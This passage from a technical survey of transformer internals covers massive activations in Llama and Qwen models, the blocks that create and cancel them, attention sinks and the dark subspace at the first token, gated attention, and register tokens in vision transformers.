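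The coordinates are fixed for each model. They are 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B. The tokens where massive activations occur vary more between models. Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, they also appear at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". GPT-2's massive activations at the first token probably account for part of what Timkey and van Schijndel measured in that model, so their results mix the two kinds of outlier.

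Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations overlap with the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are large at many tokens. They found 10 such features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of them in the coordinates with massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer, where the outliers they studied are most common.

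| | Rogue dimensions | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | most | the first, and in some models punctuation and words like "and" |
| Coordinates affected | 4 to 38 in the last layer of eight models | two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral |
| Typical size | on average 9 to 29 standard deviations above the mean | about 1,000 times the median or more |
| Layers | often most numerous in the last | from an early layer until shortly before the end |
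| Likely role | raising the logits of common words, in five of eight models | supplying a constant that attention heads use |

Massive activations barely change from one text to the next. Over 100 sequences, the larger of the two in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation was 1.1% of the mean. An ordinary value near the median had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

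Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the values do by changing them in the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the model as usual. They measured perplexity (e raised to the NLL) and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Intervention | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
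| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The model therefore depends on the presence of the massive activations, but not measurably on their variation.

### How a spike forms and disappears

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, traces where the values come from. It calls the affected tokens spike tokens and counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B contain 64 blocks. Spike tokens have values of ordinary size until block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the extreme values in a single step. The blocks after it contribute 100 to 1,000 times less in those coordinates, and since the residual stream is a running sum, the values stay almost unchanged.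 Block 62 then cancels them by adding values of nearly the same size with the opposite sign.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these the step-up and step-down blocks, and found them in all the Llama and Qwen models they examined. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the step-up block is block 14 of 72, and the step-down blocks are 70 and 72. In some models, the cancellation takes several blocks, as in Qwen2.5 14B, where it takes four of the last seven.

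The step-up block can produce such large values because of how its two halves multiply. Llama uses a gated version of the MLP:

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

The function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative. If SiLU(x) ≈ x, the block multiplies two linear functions of its input, so each output coordinate y_k is a quadratic function of h:

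y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

The matrix S_k comes from the block's weights. For most coordinates, no single direction stands out in it. For the spike coordinates of Llama 2 7B, one direction s dominates with a very large strength λ_k, and the output simplifies to

y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the state and s. The second form holds because RMSNorm gives every state a length of √d, with its scale weights folded into the matrices. For a random state, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output is about λ_k. For a state within 30 degrees of s, it is at least three quarters of d times λ_k, which is over 3,000 times as much in a model of width 4,096. A few tokens can therefore spike while the others stay ordinary.

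All the spike coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together, and their strengths λ fix the ratio between any two of them. Their size depends on a single number, cos²θ.

The first token points along s because the attention mask lets it attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore always 1, and the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix. In Llama 2 7B, this matrix and the rest of the early computation turn almost any token towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens in the first position, 31,887 became spike tokens. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training. Full stops and line breaks turn towards s in a similar way, because some early heads attend mainly to the token itself at those positions.

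The next block does not receive the spike at full size, because normalisation comes first. Take the average magnitudes in Llama 2 7B, 2,557 and 1,507, and suppose every other coordinate has a magnitude of 0.5. The length of the state is then about 2,968, and RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by 64/2,968 = 0.022:

| Coordinate | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm | After RMSNorm, if there were no spike |
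|---|---|---|---|
| 1415 | 2,557 | 55 | 1 |
| 2533 | −1,507 | −32 | −1 |
| each other | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |

The block receives a vector with two large entries and the rest close to zero. Because the ratio between the two large entries is nearly fixed, the vector is almost the same for every spike token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that the states of different spike tokens in Llama 2 7B differ before the step-up block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. They describe this nearly constant vector as an implicit parameter of the model. Attention heads can use it as a fixed key, which makes it easy to form an attention sink.

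### Disagreement over the trigger

The derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested this in six models by comparing the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU. In Llama 2 7B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the vector after SiLU was 81% as long as the one before. The figures were 0.23 and 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 12% in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues concluded that the assumption roughly holds only in Llama 2 7B.

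Mao and colleagues traced the spike to a single coordinate of the normalised input to the step-up block, which they call the gating channel. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which in one example had a value of 8.8 at the first token, where all other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. To test this, they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved into coordinate 894. The output spiked, reaching about 400 for the most extreme inputs. Moving the largest value into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead produced no spike.

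They also worked out what happens when the value x of one input coordinate i becomes very large. The output approaches

FFN(h) ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is the direction in which neuron j writes. The coefficient α_j is the product of neuron j's gate weight for coordinate i, its up weight for the same coordinate and the length of its output column. It is zero if the gate weight has the opposite sign to x, because SiLU then shuts the neuron off. For coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and this neuron writes almost entirely into the spike coordinates. The other five models have two or three dominant neurons that write in similar directions.

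The two accounts are closer than this dispute suggests. In both, the output grows with the square of the input and is concentrated in a few coordinates. The formula from Mao and colleagues itself assumes that SiLU leaves its input unchanged for the neurons that stay open. Their check covers the block's thousands of gate values together, most of which have little to do with the spike, so a model can fail it even if the assumption holds for the few neurons that matter. The accounts differ on whether a general direction or one coordinate triggers the spike, but they coincide in any model where s points mainly along the gating channel.

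One experiment casts some doubt on the idea that coordinate 894 alone triggers the massive activations. Mao and colleagues overwrote this coordinate at the first token of ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. This share was normally 0.89, but it fell to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower. The massive activations were gone at −25. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero and the values typical of ordinary tokens. If coordinate 894 were the only trigger, an ordinary value should have removed the massive activations. Either other features of the first token's state also contribute, or much smaller activations are enough to keep the share high.

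Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place more emphasis on the normalisation just before the step-up block. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's state is concentrated in coordinates with large RMSNorm weights, so after normalisation it has a much larger norm than other tokens' states. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. This fits well with the idea of a gating channel, since a large normalisation weight is one way for a single coordinate to reach a high value.

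Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation and the feed-forward block in turn to separate their effects. Removing the normalisation made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When they removed the feed-forward block, the massive activation still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. This second result counts against the idea that one layer explains the whole phenomenon, because some other part of the model must have produced the large values.

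The papers also differ on where the spike begins in some models. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Mao and colleagues place it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues report that the first token's state keeps growing after the initial jump in Llama models, so the layer identified may depend on the threshold used to define the spike. For Qwen3 8B, Shi and colleagues place the jump in layer 7, as do Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

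### Separating spikes from sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive much attention regardless of their relevance. Shi and colleagues argue that the massive activation causes the sink, because once the first token's state has collapsed onto a fixed direction, its key is the same in every text and attracts attention by default. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach a different conclusion after training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time.

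They measured sinks by the sink ratio, the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives over 30% of the attention on average. The table shows some of their results.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
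| Coordinate-by-coordinate squashing (DynamicTanh) in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Changing the normalisation removes most of the spike but leaves the sinks. An RMSNorm on each block's output limits how much a block can add to the stream in one step, so no block can add a value in the thousands. DynamicTanh treats each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others, which removes the benefit of producing a spike. The first token in the DynamicTanh model still served as a sink, by some other means. The spike and the sinks separate more cleanly in some rows than in others, since a value of 520 is far below the baseline but still above the threshold of 100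 in the 2024 definition.

Spikes can also persist without many sinks. When the training loss covered only positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell by more than two thirds while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, so part of the fall may come from testing these models at early positions that the training loss didn't cover.

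The feed-forward design matters less than the analysis of Llama 2 7B might suggest. The quadratic amplifier is an efficient way to make a spike, but models can also make one without it. A model with purely linear feed-forward blocks still had a largest activation of 688, and one with only attention blocks reached 637. Both built up these values over many layers.

A gate computed from the current state, which lets a head reduce its own output directly, removed both phenomena. This suggests that heads normally use sinks to reduce their output. In an earlier experiment consistent with this, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that do not belong to any token. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of the text did not prevent them.

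These results are compatible with the evidence that spikes sustain sinks in existing models. A model trained with the standard recipe learns sinks that depend on the spike, so removing the spike after training weakens them, as in the experiment with coordinate 894. The first token in that experiment still received 46% of the attention. It would receive about 29% in a ten-token sentence if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, so some of the sink probably survived. A model trained differently can form sinks without a spike. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) also questions whether spikes are the main cause of sinks, and proposes that both limit how much attention mixes information between tokens.

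### What a nearly constant vector can store

To serve as a memory, a value must vary with the input, and later blocks must respond to the variation. Massive activations largely fail both conditions and work like a parameter that the model recomputes for each text. Their values vary by only a few per cent, and normalisation removes most of this variation because it cancels any scaling factor that the spike coordinates share. Replacing the values with their averages changed neither perplexity nor accuracy.

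The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so its state cannot depend on the rest of the text. In a model that always starts with the same BOS token, the whole state at that position is identical for every input, including any massive activations and dark components.

Later spike tokens, such as full stops, can attend to the text before them and could hold information about it in their other coordinates. This information is hard to use while the spike lasts. In the Llama 2 7B example, normalisation reduced an ordinary coordinate from 1 to 0.01, so a later block would need very large weights to pick it up. The information stays in the stream, though, and returns to its normal scale once the step-down block has cancelled the spike, which leaves two of the 64 blocks in Llama 2 7B to act on it. Testing this possibility would require a swap test on the other coordinates, because replacing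 the spike values with their averages leaves those coordinates unchanged.

The averages also preserve the location of the spikes, which varies with the text in some models. In Llama 2 7B, a spike at the first full stop could mark the end of the first sentence for later tokens. In Mixtral, where many kinds of token can spike, the pattern of locations could carry more information. But these locations follow from punctuation and common words, so they would mostly repeat information already in the text.

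Retraining gives further evidence that the model depends on a constant and not on stored content. Shi and colleagues blanked out the first token's entire input to attention in every layer after the spike forms. This lowered a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with the blanking already in place, it learned to do almost as well without the vector, scoring 62.2.

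## Attention sinks and the dark signal at the first token

In most language models, the main attention sink is the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in Llama and similar models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In the Llama 2 models, the first token attracts this attention through a large vector that lies mostly in the dark subspace.

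### Why a head needs a sink

Many attention heads have a narrow function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Most tokens do not follow an apostrophe, but softmax weights always add up to one, so the head must still attend to something. In these cases it attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

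The choice of target matters because the head copies something from every token it attends to. Cancedda writes the head's contribution to token t as

δ_t = Σ_{s≤t} a_ts W_O W_V h_s

Here a_ts is the attention weight on token s, and W_O W_V h_s is the vector the head would add if it attended only to s. The head's contribution is a weighted average of these vectors, so it can be small only if they cancel out or if most of the weight falls on a token whose vector is short. If the vectors of ordinary tokens have length 10 and that of the BOS token has length 0.5, a head that puts 95% of its attention on BOS adds a vector of length at most 0.98, about a tenth of what it could add by attending only to ordinary tokens.

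Cancedda found that in Llama 2 models, every head copies a much shorter vector from BOS than from other tokens. The BOS vector is also darker, so what little the head adds barely affects the logits. Similarly, Gemma's apostrophe head has its shortest value vector at BOS and its longest at the apostrophe.

The sink also needs a high score. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the other 999 have equal scores, the first token's score must be higher by ln(19 × 999), or about 9.9, for that token to receive 95% of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. They still receive high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

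### How sinks came to light

Studies from 2019 had already described attention heads that seemed to attend to nothing useful. The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to let models process very long texts with limited memory. An obvious method, keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens, failed as soon as the first tokens were discarded, even when those tokens were thousands of words back.

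| Tokens that Llama 2 13B could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| first 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the original words with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model depends on the position of these tokens more than on their meaning. Removing the sink does damage because its score makes up most of the softmax denominator. If the sink had 90% of the attention, removing it makes every other weight ten times larger, and the head copies material that would otherwise have had little weight.

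Xiao and colleagues propose that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. Tokens early in a text can't attend to one in the middle. They also trained a small model with a dedicated learnable token at the start of every text. To reach its best perplexity, this model needed only that token as a sink, while an ordinary model of the same size needed two or more of the initial tokens.

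### Which components can use the dark subspace

Cancedda studied what the dark subspace is for in the base Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. He first analysed the weights, computing ‖W v_i‖ for each query, key, value and MLP input matrix W and each right singular vector v_i of the unembedding. This norm measures how strongly the component responds to a unit step along v_i. For the output matrices of heads and MLPs, he computed the equivalent measure of how strongly they can write along v_i.

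The weights show that some components can write mainly into the dark subspace, but not whether they do. These components might have been useless, and training might have pushed their output to where it would least disturb the prediction. If so, removing the dark part of their output should not make the model's predictions worse.

To check, Cancedda removed selected directions and measured the loss on 405 English web texts totaling 13,268 tokens. His filters keep only the directions with the largest singular values. He first applied them to the output of one MLP at a time.

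In the 13B model, the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 mattered far more than the others. (He counts layers from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth.) When he filtered layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last 5% of directions, which make up the dark subspace. Layer 0's weights allow it to write strongly into the dark subspace, but when he filtered that layer, the loss began to recover steadily once the filter kept about 40% of the directions. Most of layer 0's useful output must therefore lie outside the dark subspace, which the weights alone would not have shown.

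Cancedda then followed the state of the BOS token through the 13B model. The layer-3 MLP adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to that state. The vector stays in the stream until the last few layers, which erase it and write the model's prediction for the first word of a text.

This vector is the massive activation at the first token, expressed in a different basis. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later identified the MLP that writes it as the step-up block in the same model. Two coordinates account for most of the vector's length, so the direction they form must be mostly dark. In the 7B model, the layer-1 MLP writes the vector, while in the 70B model it forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

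### Removing, swapping and restoring the dark signal

The next experiments filtered the whole residual stream after a given layer and compared the results when the filter included or excluded the dark 5%.

| Intervention in Llama 2 13B | Tokens affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the filtered directions | all | loss falls sharply once the filter keeps the dark 5% |
| Replace them with those of another text, at the same position | all except BOS | no sharp fall |
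| Remove them at BOS only | BOS | the sharp fall returns |
| Remove other directions but always keep the dark 5% | all | loss stays fairly low |

The swap leaves BOS unchanged because its state is the same in every text. The loss does not change sharply when every other token receives dark content from an unrelated text, but it does when the dark content is removed from BOS alone. The damage from removing the dark subspace therefore comes mainly from losing the attention sink.

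The last row shows the effect of removing other directions while keeping the sink intact. Dropping 25% of all directions after layer 12, none of them dark, raised the NLL from 2.47 to 2.74, or perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5. This is a noticeable increase, but mild compared with the effect of losing the sink.

The generated text followed the same pattern. Cancedda removed only components that were dark to both the embedding and the unembedding matrix. With a 10% cut, the 13B model produced repetitive nonsense whether he applied the filter after layer 3 or layer 10. Removing a random 10% of directions was also disruptive after layer 3, but the model began to recover when he applied the filter after layer 4 instead. Filters that kept the dark 5% left the text coherent wherever he applied them. Heads without a sink may copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition.

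Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly enables attention sinks, rather than carrying long-range information as he had expected. The evidence for BOS's role is strong because the effect disappears and returns with that one token.

The evidence that dark content at other tokens matters little is weaker. The texts averaged only 33 tokens, which gives a model little long-range information to store, and an average loss can hide large effects on a few predictions. Cancedda got similar results when he repeated some of the tests on code samples of about 125 tokens. All the experiments used base models from one family.

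### Other tokens that draw attention

In Llama 2 13B, a few tokens besides BOS receive steady attention from later tokens. They appear as bright columns in a plot of attention weights, so Cancedda calls them attention bars. He selected them by the high average and low variance of the attention they receive, which yielded 12,236 of 404,748 token-layer combinations (3%). From about layer 13, the states of these tokens become much darker than those of other tokens.

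In the preprint of his paper, Cancedda compared the states directly and found that attention bars were no more similar to BOS than other tokens were. Their dark content therefore seemed to occupy a different part of the dark subspace, and he left open whether they were sinks. In the published version, he compared the keys that heads compute from these states. The bars' keys did resemble those of BOS, and he concluded that the bars probably act as additional sinks.

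Both findings can hold because a key matrix in this model reduces 5,120 dimensions to 128, so two very different states can produce similar keys. A token could then attract attention as BOS does while its state holds something else. These extra sinks seem less important than BOS, because the swap test replaced their dark content too and the loss did not rise sharply.

### What sinks are for

The simplest explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. This accounts for the short value vectors, the apostrophe head and the collapse that Xiao and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why so many heads would be idle so often.

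Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' states more alike. The risk grows with the number of layers and the length of the text. They derive an upper bound on how strongly a change in token i can affect the final state of token j. The bound sums over every path information can take from i to j, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If a sink takes 80% of the attention at each step, the weights on other tokens shrink to a fifth of what they would be without it, and a path with three attention steps contributes 1/125 as much.

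To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further without the BOS token. This comparison probably overstates how much BOS limits the spread, because a model that has always seen BOS may malfunction without it. In one of their own small models, trained with BOS always in first place, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

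The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and Llama 3.1 fits:

| Model | Layers | Heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

Evidence is mixed on whether training on longer texts makes attention sinks more common. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with training texts of 128 tokens, but many more with longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such trend in models with 7 billion parameters, where the sink ratio was 42% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% with 1,024 or 4,096. Widening each attention head from 8 to 128 dimensions had a much larger effect, raising the ratio from 4% to 46%. They attribute this to wider heads having more room to separate the sink's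 key from all the others.

A more geometric account comes from Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, who treat sinks as reference points, like the origin of a map, against which the model positions other tokens. They distinguish three arrangements:

- Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma use a single reference, BOS, which receives 30 to 40% of the attention.
- Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 use several weaker ones, each with 10 to 15%.
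- BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which read text in both directions, use the beginning and the end.

Ruscio and colleagues trace these differences to how each model encodes position. Llama's method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, and the first token has an angle of zero. They argue that this makes it a natural anchor. However, a score under RoPE depends only on the difference between two angles:

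(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_{j−i} k)

With RoPE, shifting every position by the same amount leaves all the attention scores unchanged, so a rotation of zero gives the first token no advantage. The attention mask does treat the first token differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also analyses sinks in a model without RoPE.

Attending to BOS can also do little to orient another token if the vector copied from it is close to zero. Ruscio and colleagues found that attention has different shapes in different models, but these shapes are also compatible with the other accounts. In a presentation of the work, they report that attention matrices stop looking random within the first eight training steps. Barbero and colleagues saw no sinks at the start of training, so this early structure may not be sinks.

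### Sinks that label other tokens

The accounts above mostly concern the first token, but Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, address sinks that appear at later tokens and depend on the text. They propose a mechanism called "catch, tag, release", in which a sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, the head copies the same vector to all of them, and later layers use this shared tag to find them again.

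They prove that a two-layer attention model can use the mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. Take the sequence 3, 8, SEP, 4, 6, for which the answer is 5. Each number x starts as the pair (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s), where s is large. The first layer scores tokens by the dot product of their pairs:

- A number's score with the separator is s.
- Its score with another number y is only xy + 1.

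The 4 and the 6 come after the separator and attend almost entirely to it, so the layer adds about s to their second coordinate as a tag. The 3 and the 8 come before the separator, so they receive no tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tagged tokens and reads the average of their first coordinates, (4 + 6)/2 = 5.

In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs clustered according to which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. To test whether this mechanism matters, they compared three ways of removing half the model's weights. The method that preserved sinks kept more of the benefit of worked examples in the prompt, while a model compressed with one of the other methods gained nothing from the examples. The methods also differ in what else they preserve, so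 the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clustering.

The mechanism requires a tag long enough for later layers to detect, whereas an idle head needs a sink with a short value vector. Zhang and colleagues accept the earlier accounts for the first token and offer theirs for later sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes the related point that sinks that look alike in an attention plot can perform different computations, such as suppressing a head's output or sharing information.

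### Models with an explicit off switch

If sinks exist because heads cannot switch off, giving heads a switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba in models with up to 15 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's state x_i:

output_i = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) ⊙ sigmoid(W_g x_i)

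The sigmoid function gives values between 0 and 1, so a gate can be near zero, which nearly removes the head's output whatever the head attends to. The table compares versions of the 15B model trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each coordinate of the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
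| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On each coordinate, but limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is the most informative because its gate also depends on the current token but can never reduce an output by more than half, and the sink remained. The gate that was the same for every input also left most of the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in their own models, where gates based only on a token's position or embedding left sink ratios of 31 to 41%. Apparently, a gate removes the sink only if it can close almost completely and responds to the context. This is good evidence for the idle-head account.

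Qiu and colleagues' results also show that capable models do not require sinks. After they extended their models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the standard version. This contradicts Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. It is still consistent with the over-mixing account, because a closed gate limits mixing just as a sink does.

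OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a different switch. As *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, each head has a learned number b that competes with the token scores in the softmax, and the model discards whatever attention b receives:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The weights on actual tokens can now add up to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary attention weights by a gate:

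g = sigmoid(log Σ_k exp(s_ik) − b)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and b = 5, the gate is 0.07, so the head keeps 7% of its normal output. If one score rises to 9, the gate rises to 0.98. Xiao and colleagues had tried the special case b = 0 in one of their small models, which still relied on its first tokens. With b fixed at zero, a head can produce almost no output only if all its scores are strongly negative.

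Newer models may therefore differ from Llama 2, where one or two MLPs write a dark vector that serves every later layer. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) needs a separate measure of sinks for GPT-OSS and finds no single persistent layer where they form in Qwen3.6. But *Attention Sinks*, the later version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, finds that sinks are just as common in recent models that normalise queries and keys.

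Researchers could test Cancedda's conclusion on gated models, which lack attention sinks. If the dark subspace mainly supports sinks, removing it from these models should do little harm. A large effect would suggest that the subspace has another function. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models but did not run this test.

### What a sink can carry

The dark vector at BOS is large, persistent and nearly invisible to the logit lens, but it cannot hide information about the input because the state at BOS is the same in every text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the asymmetry between the first token and later ones as a graph in which every later token can read from the first, but the first can read from no other.

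If a text begins with an ordinary token instead, the state at that position depends only on that token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the state can carry at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15, bits of information, which only identify the token. Even this information is hard for later blocks to read, since more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary become spike tokens when they come first, in all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested.

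The amount of attention a head gives to BOS varies with the input. It determines how much of the fixed BOS vector the head adds to the current token, so each head can record one number this way. The head computes that number at the current token, from that token's query, so the information never passes through BOS.

A sink later in the text has no such limit. A full stop, for example, can attend to the whole sentence before it, and every later token that attends to the full stop receives a copy of the same vector, so one token can broadcast a summary to the rest of the text. *Attention Sinks* reports that probes could read meaningful information from such tags, including whether a statement was true. Where full stops have massive activations, however, this information is hard to read until those activations are gone.

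Vision-language models are another exception. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in these models encode global information that shapes the output. Some of these sinks are image patches from a separate vision encoder. These encoders usually let every patch attend to every other, so a sink patch can collect information from the whole image.

To test whether the model uses the information in these tags, one could swap the value vectors of the full stops after a true and a false statement and check whether later answers change. Repeating the swap with only the dark part of the full stop's state would show whether the information lies in the dark subspace.

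## Register tokens as scratch space

Image models have another kind of spare capacity. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and turns each into a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final state represents the whole image. Every token can attend to every other because the model has no causal mask. In many of these models, a few patch tokens lose the content of their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. Register tokens, which are extra inputs with no content of their own, can take over this role.

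### High-norm patches

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated a difference between two image models, DINO and its successor DINOv2. An algorithm called LOST could use DINO's internal features to find objects in photographs without any labels. DINOv2 was better at most tasks, but LOST performed poorly with its features. DINOv2's attention maps, which show where the class token attends, had bright spots in empty parts of the image.

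The tokens at these positions had final states with roughly ten times the norm of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. The high-norm states first appeared around layer 15 of 40. They developed only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

These high-norm tokens appeared mostly on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as plain background. They were also more common near the edges, where photographs tend to show background. A patch that looks like its neighbours adds little information, so a model can overwrite it without losing much.

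Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to see what they held:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Object category, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

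A high-norm token therefore reveals less about its own patch and more about the whole image. The difference on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, is only three points, but it was 18 points in a replication by Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*

The replication also found high-norm tokens in several small models, so model size alone does not explain them. The pattern did not hold in models that process an image at a series of resolutions. In one of these, PVT-b2, high-norm tokens predicted their own position perfectly but predicted the object less accurately than ordinary tokens did.

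### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that the model needed somewhere to keep global information, so they added a few learnable vectors to the sequence of patch tokens. These registers start out the same for every image and take part in attention at every layer. The model discards them at the end. The Memory Transformer had used similar tokens for translation in 2020.

The high-norm patches disappeared in all three types of model that the team retrained with registers. In DINOv2, the high norms and the global information moved to the registers. A probe on a single register identified the type of aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. The ordinary patches held about as much local information as before.

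Adding registers raised LOST's success rate on one set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, but lowered it slightly for another model, OpenCLIP. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, but the team used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in a general-purpose design, and *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that DINOv3 adopted them after a comparison with alternatives. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports finding the same high-norm tokens in large-scale industrial training, where registers improved accuracy by 0.8% on video and 0.3% on images.

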